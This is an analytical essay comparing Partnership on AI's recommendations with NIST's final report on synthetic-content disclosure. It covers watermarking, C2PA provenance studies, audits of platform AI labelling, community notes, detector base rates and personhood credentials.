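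Partnership on AI accepted as legitimate the arguments that a model can be general-purpose infrastructure and that a mandate could burden open-source and smaller developers. But it was concerned that, within a short consultation, the experts had removed an idea that key companies had broadly supported in 2023. In Practice 6 of its own Framework, Partnership on AI had asked for indirect disclosure when developers train models. In the final code, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model providers to watermark at the model level and define "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

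I think PAI was right that this matters, but a mandate would have achieved less than the phrase "model level" suggests.

Under the code's definition, software can add the mark while the model is running, so users of an open model could still turn the marking off. The main gain would have been among businesses that use a model as supplied and might otherwise each have to arrange their own marking.

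About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. PAI had noted in the spring that Meta was staying out of a similar voluntary effort, but Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, confirmed that it would sign this code. Google linked its decision to its work on C2PA and on its own watermark, SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, added that the company was partnering with other developers, including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI, to promote trust across platforms.

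Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common way of sending queries, a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use, a shared detection service or something comparable. Until they do, a platform may have to try one company's detector after another.

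## Testing whether disclosure works, and proving that a person is human

PAI's third group of recommendations dealt with social effects and testing. PAI asked NIST to say more about the social effects of hidden signals, including which other agencies NIST might need (3a), to work with ARIA where appropriate (3b), and to expand the "Trustworthiness and Integrity" passage in the draft's metadata section (3c).

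ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST programme for sociotechnical testing, which examines an AI system together with the people who use it. NIST announced it in late May 2024, days before PAI commented, and planned checks of the model itself, red teaming, and field tests with ordinary users. PAI's questions are mostly about audiences, so field tests would suit them best. But NIST planned to begin with large language models, so labels on images were not an obvious early subject.

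NIST does not mention ARIA in the final report or its appendices. It also does not say which agencies it would need for the social questions, although it describes a detection programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and suggests coordinating with law enforcement on abuse imagery.

### The social questions NIST kept and dropped

In the final report, NIST treats social effects largely as gaps in testing. It says mainstream evaluations generally cover only whether a system is valid, reliable, safe, secure and resilient, and leave out fairness, privacy and whether anyone can explain the results. NIST also criticises past evaluations of metadata schemes. Harms modelling, the method used for C2PA, looks for ways a scheme might hurt people but does not measure whether it delivers its benefits.

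NIST reports that text detectors are more likely to mistake English writing for AI output when the writer is not a native speaker, and that students have been falsely accused of cheating because of these detectors.

The final report omits two points from the draft, though. NIST had warned that people with disabilities or limited language skills, who may regularly use generative AI to write, could face discrimination if platforms label their posts. It had also noted that civil society organisations in poorer regions may lack the capacity to use watermarking. PAI had asked for more material like this. The final report's call for research on people of different backgrounds is broader but gives researchers less to start from.

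### The user study behind both versions

NIST's draft and final report both cite an experiment by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). The researchers showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock social media feed resembling Twitter. Participants rated how much they trusted each image or video and how accurate they thought the accompanying claim was. They then saw the same feed with provenance information available on demand, in an interface that followed the C2PA specification, and rated everything again. The provenance of some posts was marked as incomplete or invalid.

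Provenance information mostly lowered participants' trust in deceptive media, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images into one. It often made their judgements of false claims more accurate, but in some cases it "overcorrected" and made their judgements of honest media less accurate. Participants trusted posts with incomplete or invalid provenance less than comparable posts without those warnings, and some came to disbelieve honest posts. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the picture. They found no significant difference between the designs and wordings they tried, so a better icon may not solve the problem.

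A mock feed is artificial, and seeing a post a second time can by itself change someone's rating. Comparing posts with different kinds of provenance is therefore more informative than looking at the overall change. Three of the five authors worked at Adobe or the BBC, and Adobe had already invested in C2PA. They had little reason to look for such an inconvenient result, which makes it somewhat more believable.

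NIST changed its account of the study between the draft and the final report. It first wrote that users lacked confidence in media without provenance information. In the final report, it wrote that users trusted content less when its provenance was marked as falsified or incomplete than when they saw no provenance, even if the content was honest. It added that showing people flawed provenance could be worse than showing them none.

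The later account is closer to the published findings but perhaps a little too strong. In their summary, Feng and colleagues compare flagged posts with counterparts that showed no flag, which is a different baseline from posts with no provenance.

The study supports PAI's call for testing, because laboratory tests of a signature or a watermark detector would not have revealed this effect. It also counts against simply adding more labels. Suppose an eyewitness takes a genuine photograph of the town hall fire and an editing program damages its provenance record. If a platform then labels the photograph "incomplete provenance", readers may doubt a true picture, and showing no label would have done less harm.

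### An AI label without an identity

Partnership on AI offered four examples of research that NIST could highlight. One was to evaluate whether audiences benefit from a signal that content is AI-generated if there is no signal of identity. For example, an "AI-generated" label on a picture of a fire describes how the picture was made, but a reader deciding whether to leave the building may care more about whether the fire service posted it.

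NIST did not include this question in the final report, but it noted a related point, that public trust may depend on who signed the content.

Research on AI labels only partly answers whether disclosure works, and the evidence is mixed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which labels helped people recognise AI content or resist misinformation. In others, labels reduced belief in true claims illustrated with AI images, or increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. A user study, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), also points out that labels can show people how an image was created, but not why.

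That last effect is a serious problem for partial labelling, because people may find the lack of a label reassuring. Some studies also found that engagement falls when a post has an AI label, which gives creators a reason not to disclose.

These results show that an AI label alone can mislead as well as help, but they do not isolate the effect of also identifying the source. Feng and colleagues tested provenance information that could combine the author, date and edits. Answering PAI's question would require comparing responses to the same post with an AI label, with a label that also names the post's source, and with no label. Platforms have begun to show partial information about the source. For example, a YouTube label may include the words "Info from OpenAI", which identifies the company behind the tool but not the person who used it.

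### Missing signals and false ones

PAI also proposed measuring how much real-world content carries inaccurate or manipulated signals, such as a fake C2PA label or a doctored watermark. NIST came closest to what PAI wanted on this point. Its research topics for watermarking include how often users try to remove or forge watermarks and how often they succeed. NIST lists no matching topic for metadata, which can also carry false signals. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the C2PA specifications guarantee detection of changes to the credentials themselves, but of changes to only certain parts of the file they describe.

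The best recent audit measures a different error, missing signals. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable provenance signals. The researchers posted the files from empty accounts on four platforms, where each platform's formats allowed, and checked for automatic labels a day later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

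| Platform | Uploads labelled | Detection methods the platform names |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Meta's own AI tools, industry-standard signals |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | TikTok's own AI effects, C2PA metadata |
| X | 7 of 17 | None |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA metadata, an internal system |

Nobody in this test had tried to hide where the files came from, so they were about as easy to label as real uploads could be. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but neither labelled the files from OpenAI's tools, even though those files had verifiable C2PA credentials. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, where viewers need one or two clicks to find them.

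The researchers then downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere, the new platform may have much less information for labelling it.

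Labelling seems to be improving. In an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues describe, YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 14%. The two tests used different files and tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but Instagram's rise to 82% is hard to explain by those differences alone.

The results for real posts were worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August 2026, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as terms about AI. They examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms had applied AI labels to only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified in contexts such as elections and public security. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

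This sample is small, and the coders sometimes disagreed. Pairs of coders reached kappa scores of 0.59 to 0.69 on the main judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The coders counted a post as generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they will have missed some convincing fakes. Platforms may have missed more of those too.

This kind of audit reveals little about the opposite mistake, putting an AI label on human work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels something they made themselves. TikTok and YouTube emphasise that users cannot remove AI labels. Without appeals, a platform has one less way to learn how often its labels are wrong.

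### Labels compared with community notes

PAI also proposed comparing labels, visible watermarks and disclosure fields with other ways of giving people context, such as community notes. On X, users write these notes for posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes before they appear beneath the posts. Users can explain in a note that a picture of a fire is real but five years old, which people would not learn from an accurate AI label.

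NIST does not mention community notes in the final report. The closest it comes is noting that many platforms have tried labelling state-owned media and manipulated media, with unclear effects on the quality of information.

Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos that covered five years of X posts with notes added by other users. About 11% of the notes referred to AI generation, while only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. Other users were evidently supplying information that the people posting had left out.

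This does not show that notes work better than labels. The sample contains only posts that someone had annotated, and the figures measure who mentions AI, not what readers believe afterwards. Notes also need time and volunteers, so they probably don't suit the large volume of ordinary AI content. The comparison PAI wanted would randomly assign people to see posts with a label, a note, both or neither. It would include true posts as well as false ones, because otherwise a tool could appear to work just by making people doubt everything.

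X would be a natural place to study the question. According to a UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026, it had no specific AI-labelling measures apart from community notes. By August it was applying AI labels automatically.

### A benchmark for manipulated disclosures

PAI's remaining proposal was a benchmark for monitoring how people deploy manipulated disclosures, because it wanted to know how much manipulation is happening outside the laboratory. In Section 4, NIST covers the related task of testing whether an attack works. It describes how evaluators try to remove, distort and forge watermarks, and warns that defences which withstand one set of attacks may fail against another.

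How often a detector's flags are correct depends on how common synthetic content is. NIST asks whether rates such as catching 80% of synthetic content while wrongly flagging 1% of authentic content are good enough. Suppose a platform runs a detector with those rates on a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic. It correctly flags 8,000 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 990,000 authentic posts, which is 9,900. More than half of the flags are therefore wrong. If half of the posts were synthetic, only about 1% of the flags would be wrong. Likewise, nobody can interpret the score of a detector of forged provenance signals without an estimate of how common forgeries are.

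Outside researchers have trouble making such estimates. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not filter it for labelling decisions on any of the four platforms. The platforms' official research interfaces did not include AI labels either, so the team had to scrape posts. A monitoring benchmark would need better data from platforms and a good test design. NIST could have outlined the test design without new legal powers.

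### Proving that a person is human

Under its fourth heading, Partnership on AI (PAI) requested privacy-preserving ways to prove that a person is human (4a). It introduced the request by pointing to the phrase "Asserting ownership of content" in the draft's summary, and argued that NIST could also cover how people know they are interacting with a real human.

NIST removed that phrase from the final summary. Ownership still appears elsewhere, for example as something a watermark can record. But it never closely matched PAI's concern, because a company can own a picture that no human made.

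NIST did not add what PAI asked for, and neither the main text nor the appendices discusses personhood or ways to verify that an online user is human. The closest material is about identity. An appendix lists NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines for federal agencies, and the metadata section considers creators who sign in their own names. NIST does recognise the underlying danger, warning that cloned voices can trick people into approving fraudulent payments. It also had a fair reason to leave this topic out, because the executive order had assigned it a report on synthetic content, not online identity.

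Signing in one's own name reveals too much for PAI's purposes, because a dissident may want to show that she is human without identifying herself. *Personhood Credentials*, by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposed a way to do this in August 2024, between PAI's comment and the final report. Claire Leibowicz of PAI was a co-author. NIST did not cite the paper.

A personhood credential has two defining properties. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can use it without letting websites or the issuer trace her activity. For example, a resident might visit a government office that checks that she is a real person and does not already have a credential. Her phone creates a secret number, which the office certifies without learning it. When she joins a local forum, her phone shows that it holds a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic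 method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.

The phone also combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. If she tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym, and the forum can refuse the account. On another website she gets a different pseudonym, and the two sites cannot tell that both pseudonyms belong to the same person.

This cryptography does not address the main privacy objections. The office may still collect identity documents or biometric data when it issues the credential. Websites could also start demanding credentials where people now speak anonymously, and an issuer that can refuse or revoke credentials would have considerable power. Some people could be excluded because they have no identity documents or suitable phone, or cannot travel to an office.

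Adler and colleagues recognised these risks and favoured several issuers with different ways to qualify, so that no single institution controls access. This weakens the limit of one credential per person, since someone could collect one from each issuer. They accepted this compromise because limiting each person to a few accounts would still obstruct anyone trying to run thousands. People could also sell or lend their credentials. Expiry dates and repeat checks would reduce this but not prevent it.

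The best-known deployment is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded. It uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises and check that they have not enrolled before. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to temporarily stop collecting personal data in the country. As the order illustrates, regulators may still object to what an issuer collects at enrolment, even if the system strongly protects privacy when people use it.

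PAI's request, as worded, also goes beyond what these credentials can show. A credential can show that a person controls an account, but she can still paste in text from a chatbot or let an AI agent post for her. The credential would help a forum limit fake accounts, and it might help a reader know that somebody is answerable for a post. It would not show that the content itself "comes from an authentic human". That would require a trustworthy record of how she made it.
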